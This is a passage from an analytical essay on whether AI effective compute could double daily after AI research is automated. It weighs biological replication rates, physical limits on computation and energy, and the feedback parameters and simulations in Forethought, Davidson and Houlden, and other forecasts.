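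Binder left nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) out of his calculated limits. He thinks it would still need weeks to double the energy supply if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country. If it could do everything on the spot, he can't rule out a doubling in several days, which is still slower than one doubling a day.

### From fruit flies to chips

The case for chips that double daily therefore depends more on biology than on industry. At 29°C, a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female lays up to 100 eggs a day. Davidson and colleagues start with one adult pair. The 200 eggs from the first two days are all adults by the eighth day, which makes 202 flies, or one doubling every 1.2 days. Binder's delay formula gives a similar rate for a population that keeps breeding. If each female produces 50 daughters a day after a seven-day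 delay, the population doubles every 1.1 days.

These are the best values for each step, and Davidson and colleagues call their own calculation naive. They cite no measurement of how fast a real population grows. But harsher conditions change the result less than one might expect. If the flies took ten days to mature and only a quarter as many daughters survived to breed, the population would still double about every two days.

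Flies manage this by having many offspring, even though each one takes a week to grow. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed machines. Replication time grows roughly with the fourth root of mass. Their trend line gives six and a half days for something that weighs about a milligram, as a fruit fly does. Something that copied itself in one day would typically weigh about half a microgram, around 2,000 times less than the fly.

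To multiply the way flies do, a factory would have to start a new factory every half hour and finish each one within a week. A fly can do the equivalent because its eggs are tiny and the larva does most of the building itself, out of food that already contains the energy and complex molecules it needs. Industry would need something like an egg, a small and cheap machine that could grow into a factory using whatever materials were around it. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought imagines such machines, which nobody has built, multiplying by instinct and then switching to building more complex equipment.

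Forethought also worries that flies are too weak and simple to rebuild an economy, so it offers rats as a more cautious comparison. In good conditions, rats double their numbers in about six weeks. If the stock of chips doubled that quickly, it would be growing six or seven times as fast as it does now, far short of the 275 times needed to double daily.

A perfect copy of the fly would still have a brain that can only control a fly, whereas a general-purpose chip can run any program written for it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and concede that flexible computing power might take longer to make. Fly brains would add to effective compute only if someone could load a training program into them.

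Davidson and colleagues reply that evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible way to copy computing power, so machines designed to do so could be faster. Other living things already multiply faster. Some bacteria double in hours, and the fastest algae double every couple of hours with only light, air and minerals. There may be no general rule that forbids even faster growth. Kolchinsky argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) that a known formula for the energy self-copying systems waste does not limit their speed. Mehta and Kondev derive a shortest doubling time from the constants of physics in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), but it applies to chemical self-replicators, not factories.

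Binder finds the comparison with algae misleading for a different reason. Algae cannot generate electricity, hold a large structure together or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. The same objection applies to flies. Organisms multiply quickly partly because they don't make the things a chip industry needs, such as pure silicon and patterns accurate to a few nanometres. A replicator that could make those might lose much of that speed.

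Another critic, a reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, and it applies even more to the daily doubling of chips based on flies, because nobody has a design for it. Binder's annual doubling uses processes that run today, and his limit of one to three weeks uses a design with a list of parts.

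In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. If the stock of chips also doubled weekly, it would supply one-seventh of a daily doubling of effective compute. Software and better chip designs would have to supply the rest. Unless chip designs could double in performance within a few days, software would still need to improve more than 100 times as fast as it recently has.

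## How far away the physical limits are

The faster software, chip technology and chip production improve, the sooner they reach their physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software has room to improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), chip technology by 6, and chip production on Earth by 5. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another 9 OOMs. Davidson and colleagues give the same estimates for chip technology and for production on Earth, but about 13 OOMs for software. Forethought presents its paper as a rough research note, and the evidence is much better for chips and energy than for software.

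A hard physical limit applies to any technology, whereas an effective limit is as far as anyone can get in practice, which may be well short of the hard limit. Physics sets hard limits on how much energy the sun supplies and how little energy it takes to erase information. No known law sets a limit on how efficiently a computer could learn, so the software estimate starts from a comparison with people.

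### Human learning as a benchmark

Forethought compares the computation needed to train an AI with the computation a brain does while a person grows up, which it puts at 10²⁴ FLOP. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's abilities. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries about 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If modelling each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the whole brain needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough. At that rate, a billion seconds, or about 32 years, of computation comes to 10²⁴ FLOP.

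The comparison uses a future model that Forethought called GPT-6 and assumed would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. Forethought got this number by assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. (It wrote this in March 2025, so the number is not an estimate for the models OpenAI later released under that name.) If each of the model's computations were as useful as one of the brain's, people would learn with 100,000 times less computation than the model, and software would have at least 5 OOMs of room to improve.

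Both numbers could be quite different. Carlsmith's range for a lifetime of learning is 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 7 OOMs. He put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP a second at less than 10 per cent. If it did, people would learn less efficiently than the imagined GPT-6. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used only 2.7 OOMs more compute than a human lifetime of learning.

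Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI to fully automate AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train. That makes the gap 4 orders of magnitude, though they allow for anything from 2 to 6. If developers train that system with less compute, software will have less room to improve afterwards.

### Guesses about learning better than people do

People are unlikely to be the most efficient learners possible. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to do better and guess how much each might save.

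| Possible improvement | Why people fall short | Guessed gain |
|---|---|---|
| More data | Life is too short to train such a large brain fully | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More relevant data | An expert spends at most eight hours a day on relevant learning | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | Most teaching material is far from ideal | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints | Signals travel slowly, and synapses respond only to nearby activity | 3 to 100 times |
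| Best human traits combined | No one person has all the helpful mutations | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome holds at most a billion bits | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination | People have to communicate through language | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to about 7,000, or 4 OOMs, and the high ones to 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 5 OOMs between GPT-6 and human learning gives a total of 9 to 15 OOMs. Forethought's figure of 12 is the midpoint.

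Only the first guess comes from a detailed calculation. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a model should train on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. If synapses count as parameters, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses should get 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. Davidson and Houlden assume it gets one piece a second, or about a billion in 30 years, which is two million times too few. According to the Chinchilla results, a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain using 4.5 OOMs less training compute.

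That calculation applies a rule for language models to the brain, which may follow a completely different one, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. Their assumption that the brain takes in one piece of data a second is also arbitrary. Carlsmith notes that people can recognise about ten images a second, and an image contains far more information than a word. If the brain takes in more data than Davidson and Houlden assume, it is less undertrained and the gain is smaller.

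The gains also lead to an absurd result if they all go towards reducing training compute. Ten OOMs less than the compute of a human lifetime is 10¹⁴ FLOP, so an H100 could train a human-level model in a tenth of a second. Davidson and Houlden therefore mean that the same compute could train a much more capable model. This makes their estimate hard to check, because researchers usually measure how much less compute new methods need to reach an old level of capability. Davidson and Houlden cite a 100-fold reduction over three years at GPT-2's level, and know of none much bigger. Even the disputed 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 was only 4.3 OOMs.

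One reader of their paper asked why a better learning algorithm should help 3- to 30-fold rather than 300-fold or 3 million-fold, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The reader also worried that the mathematics would make the forecast look better supported than it was. Davidson agreed that this factor, which covers every improvement not listed elsewhere, was especially ungrounded. He had asked various people how AI might learn better than the brain and how much each improvement would help. He accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than his model allowed and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He still thought the guesses were worth something, because the people he asked could have failed to think of any large improvement.

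The objection seems right, and the true figure could also be lower than the model allows. When Davidson reran the model with an upper bound of 16 orders of magnitude above human learning instead of 10, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from about 15 per cent to about 25 per cent, but the chance of three years' progress barely changed.

### The least energy a calculation can use

The world's computing power equals the total electrical power that chips use multiplied by the number of operations they do per joule. Forethought therefore measures progress in chip technology by operations per joule, and progress in chip production by the total power that chips use.

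The physicist Rolf Landauer found a limit on operations per joule in 1961. As *The physics of forgetting* explains, a computer can copy information without wasting energy, but erasing a bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, or 27°C, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

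Ordinary arithmetic erases information. If a computer adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, the original numbers can't be recovered, because 2 and 6 give the same result. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result reduces 16 bits to 8, a loss of 8 bits. Forethought rounds the loss up to 10 bits to allow for intermediate steps, which makes the limit about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It estimates that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

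The gap is almost the same for newer chips. NVIDIA lists 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit training operations a second for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, the 2026 generation. That is 7 × 10¹² per joule, or 6.7 OOMs below the limit. With 4-bit numbers, the chips do twice as many operations per joule, but each operation needs to erase only about half as many bits, so the gap is the same. These figures are for peak speeds. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10¹² operations per joule for real work, because chips spend time idle and data centres also need energy for cooling and moving data. That makes the gap 7.5 OOMs.

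The distance to the limit depends more on how many bits each operation erases than on the choice of chip. Carlsmith calculated that an ideal computer using the brain's 20 watts could do about 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, but only about 10¹⁹ if its multipliers worked like today's. Those multipliers erase about 700 bits per operation instead of 10, which would put Rubin only 4.9 OOMs below the limit. Six OOMs is therefore a reasonable hard limit for this kind of computing, but it assumes circuits that waste almost nothing.

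### What today's kind of chip could reach

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far CMOS, the technology behind practically all of today's processors, could improve. They calculated the energy per operation from the transistors that switch and the wires that carry the signals:

E = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

N is the number of transistors that switch in each operation, and each has one wire to charge. Q is the energy per switch, C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is its length and V is the voltage. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in each operation. Control circuits and other overheads could raise N to 3,000. Q must be 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor that used less would not store bits reliably.

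Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the H100. Forethought's figure of 2 orders of magnitude for the current technology comes from this estimate. One standard deviation either way is a factor of five, so the possible improvement over the H100 could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Rubin does 1.4 × 10¹³ 4-bit training operations per joule, so the central estimate leaves room for about a 340-fold improvement over Rubin.

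*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more pessimistic typical estimate of the CMOS floor, 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. But the Rubin data centre would use about 70 femtojoules per 4-bit operation at peak speed, even counting the power for the whole site, so the 100-femtojoule floor cannot apply to the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

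It is unclear whether the brain shows that much better hardware is possible. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain does 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, about the same as Rubin. Sharma gives a range of 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion, because researchers disagree about what counts as an operation. Even his highest figure is less than 3 OOMs better than Rubin, so the rest of the 6 OOMs has no example in nature.

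### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. If the computer that added 3 and 5 kept the 3 along with the 8, it would lose no information, because it could recover the 5 by subtraction. In reversible computing, every step keeps enough information to be undone. The leftover numbers would soon fill the memory, but the computer could copy its final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which would clear the leftovers without erasing any information. According to Carlsmith, computers could in theory do arbitrarily complicated calculations with very few erasures and a manageable amount of extra computation and memory.

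Today's chips discharge their transistors quickly and lose most of the stored energy as heat. A reversible chip has to switch more gradually to recover that energy, so it does fewer operations a second. Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate because designers would have to change the circuits substantially. Reversible computing could raise the limit on operations per joule, but an AI company might need many more chips to do the same work in the same time.

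### How much power AI could use

Energy does not limit the number of chips today. Ho and colleagues estimated that the electricity to run a $30,000 H100 for five years would cost about $3,000. But if chip factories kept multiplying, the chips would eventually need more power than the world could supply.

Forethought estimated that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and could use 100 times that share. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by about 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

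More recent data support this. According to Sharma, the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. He puts AI's share at 5 to 30 per cent, or 2.4 to 14 gigawatts. Epoch AI more recently counted chips equivalent to 15 million H100s, which would draw 10.5 gigawatts at 700 watts each. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but cooling and other equipment add to the total, so 10 gigawatts is a reasonable round estimate.

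Binder estimated that solar panels on all the world's land would generate 6,000 terawatts. If AI used 10 to 30 per cent of that, its power supply could grow between 60,000-fold and 180,000-fold, or about 5 OOMs. But people need land for other things, so the effective limit is lower. With panels on 5 per cent of the land, AI's power supply could grow by only 3.5 to 4 OOMs.

AI's total computing power tripled in 2025, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the hardware gets about 40 per cent more efficient each year. AI's power use is therefore roughly doubling every year, which uses up 0.3 OOMs of the remaining room annually.

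The sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Forethought adds 9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) for capturing all of it, which brings the total for chip production to 14. But 14 OOMs above 10 gigawatts is 10²⁴ watts, about 0.3 per cent of the sun's output. If AI used 10 to 30 per cent, the total would be about 16 OOMs.

A single training run could not use all that power in the usual way. If the chips circled the sun at the Earth's distance, a signal would take about 17 minutes to cross from one side of the orbit to the other. A run of 500,000 steps, with one crossing per step, would take 16 years. The chips could still run many separate AIs.

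### How long daily doubling could last

The table adds up Forethought's estimates and converts them into the time they would last at a steady pace.

| What can improve | Room in OOMs | Time at one doubling a day | Time at one doubling a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 40 days | 9 months |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 60 days | 14 months |
| Software, chip technology and production on Earth | 23 | 76 days | 18 months |
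| All of these, with the sun's energy | 32 | 106 days | 2 years |

These times are much less uncertain than the limits. If the room for better software were a million times larger than Forethought estimates, it would last only 20 days longer at one doubling a day. Daily doubling for a year would take 110 OOMs, more than three times the largest total in the table. The times in the table also overstate how long daily doubling could last, because progress would use up some of the room while speeding up to that rate.

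The limits also cap the average speed over a year. Effective compute has recently grown by about one OOM a year, so if software could improve by only 12 more OOMs and did so within a year, the average would be 12 times the recent pace, however high the peak speed. Davidson and Houlden do not expect thirty years of progress in one year without a new paradigm, because that would take 30 OOMs from software alone.

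Progress can slow long before it reaches any limit. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 but only every 2.7 years after that, though today's chips are still millions of times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. Leading AI chips have improved a little faster, doubling in efficiency every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, CMOS would take about 17 years to use up the 340-fold improvement it may have left.

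Software progress might slow down in the same way, but nobody knows when. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns to software research fall steadily and reach zero at the effective limit, but they acknowledge that the decline could come earlier or later. Returns might fall much earlier if further improvements need experiments too large for the available chips, or they might not fall until only one order of magnitude of improvement is left.

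## Whether progress would speed up enough before the limits

Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to make software progress eight times faster. It would then have to become another 27 times faster for effective training compute to double daily. With a fixed stock of chips, that further speed-up can come only from automated researchers improving the software they run on.

Software improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and each one uses up some of the room left below the effective limit. Software efficiency could double daily only if the feedback were strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements for many doublings in a row.

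### How one doubling changes the next

Davidson and Houlden start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation, simplified here:

growth rate of software = constant × L^(λα) × S^(−β)

S is the level of software and L is the amount of cognitive labour working on it. The compute available for experiments doesn't change, so it is part of the constant. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to compute, λ measures how much researchers working in parallel lose by duplicating each other's efforts, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

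Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S, because better software gives the lab more or better AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λα − β). When software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα − β), so its doubling time changes by 2^(β − λα). Writing p for λα and r for λα/β gives their rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

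The parameter p measures the gain from parallel effort. If the lab suddenly had twice as many researchers, software progress would be 2^p times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3, the product of a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5, so twice the researchers would raise the pace by 23 per cent. Their median β is 0.25, which means that each doubling of software makes further improvements harder, which alone would lower the pace by 16 per cent. The two effects nearly cancel, so each doubling goes only 3.5 per cent faster than the one before.

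Those medians make r equal to 1.2. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains why r must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Each doubling of cumulative research involves twice as much work as the last, but has to take less time if progress is to accelerate. When r is exactly 1, software doubles once with each doubling of research. The AI workforce is then twice as productive but has twice as much to do, so the growth rate stays the same.

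How quickly progress would accelerate depends heavily on how far r exceeds 1. If r stayed at 1.2, software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled. At 2.5, it would have to double between five and six times. If r were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last, so progress would be fastest right after full automation.

The rule assumes that p never changes, however many researchers the lab has. After 50 doublings of software, the simulated lab has the equivalent of a quadrillion times as many researchers as it started with, and the next doubling still adds 23 per cent to the pace. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell calls this kind of extrapolation implausible. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do the tasks at the same time and combine the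 results. Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion. But with the median parameters, the margin is only a few percentage points. Progress would slow down if doubling the researchers added less than 19 per cent to the pace instead of 23.

### The evidence for r

Davidson and Houlden measure software by how much useful research the AI can do on a given set of chips. An improvement doubles software if it helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. They estimate that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of software, because a lab can use it to train more capable AI as well as AI that needs less compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

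Because they use this unit, their simulation starts from a software doubling time of three months, even though they think training efficiency has been doubling every six months. Both figures describe the same progress, so the three-month figure doesn't conflict with slower growth in effective compute.

The best data on r come from an Epoch AI analysis of computer vision. Davidson and Houlden adjust its result five times to estimate r for automated AI research.

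| Adjustment | Reason | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled | 1.4 |
| Capabilities | A doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of software | 2.8 |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools also improve AI | 4 |
| Fixed compute for experiments | Past researchers could run more experiments every year | 3 |
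| Fixed scale of hardware | Past researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale | 1.7 |
| Later starting point | Researchers will have found more of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the first only because large adjustments, several of them guesses, nearly cancel out. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a log scale, which gives a 58 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first. Epoch AI's estimates of r for other kinds of software also vary widely, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem solvers.

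As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimate r using only the cost of running AI, without counting better capabilities. They get 1 to 2, which they call broadly consistent with their median. However, they leave out the reductions for fixed experiments and fixed hardware that they made in the main estimate, which would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8. The case for acceleration therefore depends on better capabilities being worth much more than extra copies, which is plausible but much harder to measure.

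The reduction for fixed hardware may also be too small. Davidson and Houlden base it on OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to reach one fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months, compared with nine months in Epoch AI's analysis. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year in small training runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If Davidson and Houlden had used the ratio between these two language-model rates, their median r would be about 0.9.

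In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms help until their efficiency matches the amount of compute, and after that they add nothing until the lab gets more chips. But recent improvements may work best at large scale simply because researchers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for different methods.

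On this evidence, r seems about as likely as not to exceed 1, which is slightly less likely than Davidson and Houlden assume. The data don't rule out an r of 2 or more, which daily doubling would require.

### How fast software could get

Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount at every doubling until it reaches zero at the effective limit. Progress is fastest when r falls to 1. If the limit is 88 doublings away, r reaches 1 after 53 doublings if it starts at 2.5, but after only 15 if it starts at 1.2.

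Adding up the gains until then gives the peak. With D doublings to the limit and a starting value of r, the pace itself doubles

pD[1 − 1/r − ln(r)/r]

times before it starts to fall. Davidson and Houlden report averages over months and years, so this formula and the speeds below are calculations from their rule, not results they published.

A D of 88 fits Davidson and Houlden's results, although a footnote in their paper implies 44. They put the limit between 6 and 16 years of progress away at the recent overall pace, with a median of 11, and the footnote converts years into doublings at four a year. But their results count one year of overall progress as two years of software progress, or eight doublings of three months each, so ten years of overall progress would take 80 doublings. At four doublings a year, even the most distant limit would be only 64 doublings away, and no simulation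 could have reached ten years of progress, yet 18 per cent of them did so within a single year.

Eleven orders of magnitude is about 37 doublings. That would be the right number if a doubling of training efficiency counted as one doubling of software instead of two, though r would then be lower too. The table shows how much the distance to the limits matters, assuming a p of 0.3 and an eightfold initial speed-up. It halves the software speed to get overall progress, because software contributed about half of recent progress and the chips are fixed.

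| Starting r | Further speed-up after automation, D = 88 | Peak software speed, D = 88 | Peak overall speed, D = 88 | Peak overall speed, D = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.3 times | 10 times recent | 5 times recent | 4.5 times recent |
| 1.7 | 6 times | 50 times recent | 25 times recent | 9 times recent |
| 2.5 | 70 times | 570 times recent | 290 times recent | 24 times recent |
| 3.6 | 820 times | 6,500 times recent | 3,300 times recent | 67 times recent |

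With the median r, acceleration adds almost nothing. Overall progress peaks at about five times its recent pace, and effective compute doubles about every three weeks at its fastest. With an r of 2.5, progress speeds up by a further factor of about 70, more than twice what daily doubling requires. If D is 37, that factor falls to six because r drops below 1 much sooner.

If D is 88 and the other parameters have their median values, software reaches the speed needed for daily doubling when r starts above about 2.2. Under Davidson and Houlden's range for r, the chance of that is a little under one in four. That is far higher than their headline forecasts might suggest, but it depends on a model with no minimum time for training or testing. The highest speed in the table would double effective compute about every 50 minutes, but waiting for training runs and test results would limit the lab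 to a much lower speed.

The assumed decline in r matters just as much. Suppose r starts at 2.5 but falls steadily to 1 over the first ten doublings, perhaps because the remaining improvements need experiments too large for the lab's chips. The pace then rises only 2.3-fold, and overall progress peaks at about nine times its recent speed. If r stayed at 2.5, the pace would rise 27-fold within about 26 doublings. Nobody has observed r near the limits of software, so the evidence can't show which case is right.

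### Three years of progress in one, or ten

Davidson and Houlden simulated many combinations of parameters and forecast a chance of about 60 per cent that three years of progress would happen in one year, and about 20 per cent that ten years of progress would. In about 40 per cent of the runs, the three years of progress take at most four months. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's o3 came three years after ChatGPT.

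The first forecast could come true with little acceleration. If r is exactly 1, software has to progress six times as fast as it has recently to deliver three years of overall progress in a year, which is less than the median initial speed-up of eight times. A run with every parameter at its median makes three years of progress in about seven and a half months, and a little over four years of progress in the whole year.

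Ten years is much harder, because software needs enough room to improve as well as enough acceleration. Under Davidson and Houlden's ranges, r has a 58 per cent chance of starting above 1, and the limit has a 60 per cent chance of being more than ten years away. Multiplying the two gives a 35 per cent chance of both. The simulations produce about half that, because progress slows well before it reaches the limit, and an r only slightly above 1 may not speed progress up in time.

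A run with an r of 2.5 and the other parameters at their medians shows how daily doubling could fit into such a year. Software doubles 60 times in about three and a half months. For about eight days in the middle, it improves fast enough to double effective compute at least daily, and makes four and a half years' worth of progress. It then slows sharply as it nears the limit. Over the whole year, software makes just over ten years' worth of progress, although its peak speed is about 290 times the recent pace.

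Even Davidson and Houlden's most distant limit allows only 16 years of progress, so a year of much faster progress would require a limit further away, however fast progress was at its peak. They think thirty years of progress in one year would more likely come from a new paradigm that brought large gains in capability with little growth in effective compute.

Davidson and Houlden's main simulation also leaves out the years before full automation, but another version lets AI's contribution to research grow gradually over five years. In that version, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes, while the chance of ten years' progress rises to 32 per cent. They attribute the increase to more optimistic parameters, since a simulation that begins earlier starts with a higher r and more room to improve, so it isn't evidence that gradual automation makes an explosion more dramatic.

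### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Davidson and Houlden begin with a lab where AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI helps enough today for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithms and the inputs to research have both been growing about threefold a year. It estimates from Epoch AI's data that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The next doubling will take no longer than the last only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort. Each point therefore has to raise effort by about 15 per cent, which is roughly how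 much more productive Claude Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's researchers than Opus 4.7 did.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per point for recent models. They spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The reported gain is probably too high, and it measures only the productivity of labour, which is one input to research among others. If labour had half the weight, the overall gain would be between 4 and 5 per cent per point.

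Their product plays the same role as r. At 9 per cent per point, it is about 0.56, compared with the median starting value of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden expect after full automation. The feedback would have to roughly double in strength to reach that value. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

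The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain than the 9 per cent estimate. If algorithms have been improving sixfold a year instead of threefold, and research inputs have grown at the same rate as assumed, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent and today's AI would already be close to it. The threshold rises if research inputs have grown more than threefold a year, which is quite possible because labs have been using much more compute to run AI coding agents. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

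Forecasters thought even a modest acceleration was unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave it an 8 per cent chance.

### Growth spurts

Progress can start to accelerate and then stop accelerating, even when software as a whole could still improve a lot. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It could happen if AI is good at improving only some parts of the training process.

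Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a lab's training compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The compute needed for the same work falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the lab's overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Improving the same process further would hardly help, so the lab has to wait until AI or a person can improve the other one. A process may also be close to its own limit. If the code that runs calculations on the chips already reaches half of their maximum speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast.

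They expect AI to help most with work whose results a lab can check easily, such as making models cheaper to run, and least with new model designs. A speedup might therefore start earlier than the explosion Davidson and Houlden simulate but end much sooner.

AI might also become much better at research that has clear scores without improving as much at anything else. Algorithmic progress could then keep accelerating while broader capabilities and the economy grew steadily. Effective compute would then be a misleading measure of progress, because a doubling in a day would not bring the broad improvement in capability that past doublings did. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but they add that a narrow system might discover something that improves capabilities broadly, such as a way for models to learn efficiently while in use.

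### Adding chips and the economy

The models discussed so far mostly hold the stock of chips fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the feedback between several kinds of research and the wider economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, better software helps people design better chips, better chips help software research, and the extra economic output pays for more of both.

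These connections can produce acceleration that no sector could sustain alone. Suppose that 1 per cent better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.8 per cent and in chips by 0.4 per cent, and that 1 per cent better chips raise the yearly improvement in chips by 0.5 per cent and in software by 0.3 per cent. Alone, each sector's percentage growth would slow, because its yearly improvement would rise by a smaller percentage than its level. But if software gets 1 per cent better and chips get 0.76 per cent better, their yearly improvements rise by 1.03 and 0.78 per cent, so percentage growth in both sectors speeds up slightly.

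In a simulation based on recent trends, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The result makes eventual acceleration more plausible than software alone does, but it is weak evidence about top speed. Real growth can't become infinite, and its path just before the predicted singularity depends on limits and delays. If each doubling took 12 per cent less time than the one before, as in the rule with an r of 2.5, daily doubling would begin only about nine days before the singularity. A small delay in making chips or training models could prevent daily doubling altogether.

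The wider loops also work more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calibration partly for this reason and partly because including them would mean estimating five more relationships, such as how much AI capabilities raise economic output. An AI company can start a smaller version of the loop on its own by spending its extra revenue on chips and data. Companies already do this, although investors still fund much of the spending.

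### Forecasts based on research skill

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, depend less on economic data and more on what AI researchers could do at each level of skill. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people would need, without help from AI, to get from one milestone to the next. It then divides that time by a speed multiplier, which reaches 2,000 at the last milestone. At that multiplier, an advance that would take people a century would take AI about 18 days.

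The multiplier of 2,000 is relative to people working at the same stage, so it isn't comparable to the 200-fold speed-up in software that daily doubling requires. By then the remaining problems would be so hard that people might progress far more slowly than they do now. In December 2025, a warning was added that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

In a very rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden estimate that *AI 2027* forecasts about six years of progress in the eight months after AI surpasses the best human coders, and perhaps ten years in 13 months. In the same comparison, their own simulations give about a 20 per cent chance of faster progress.

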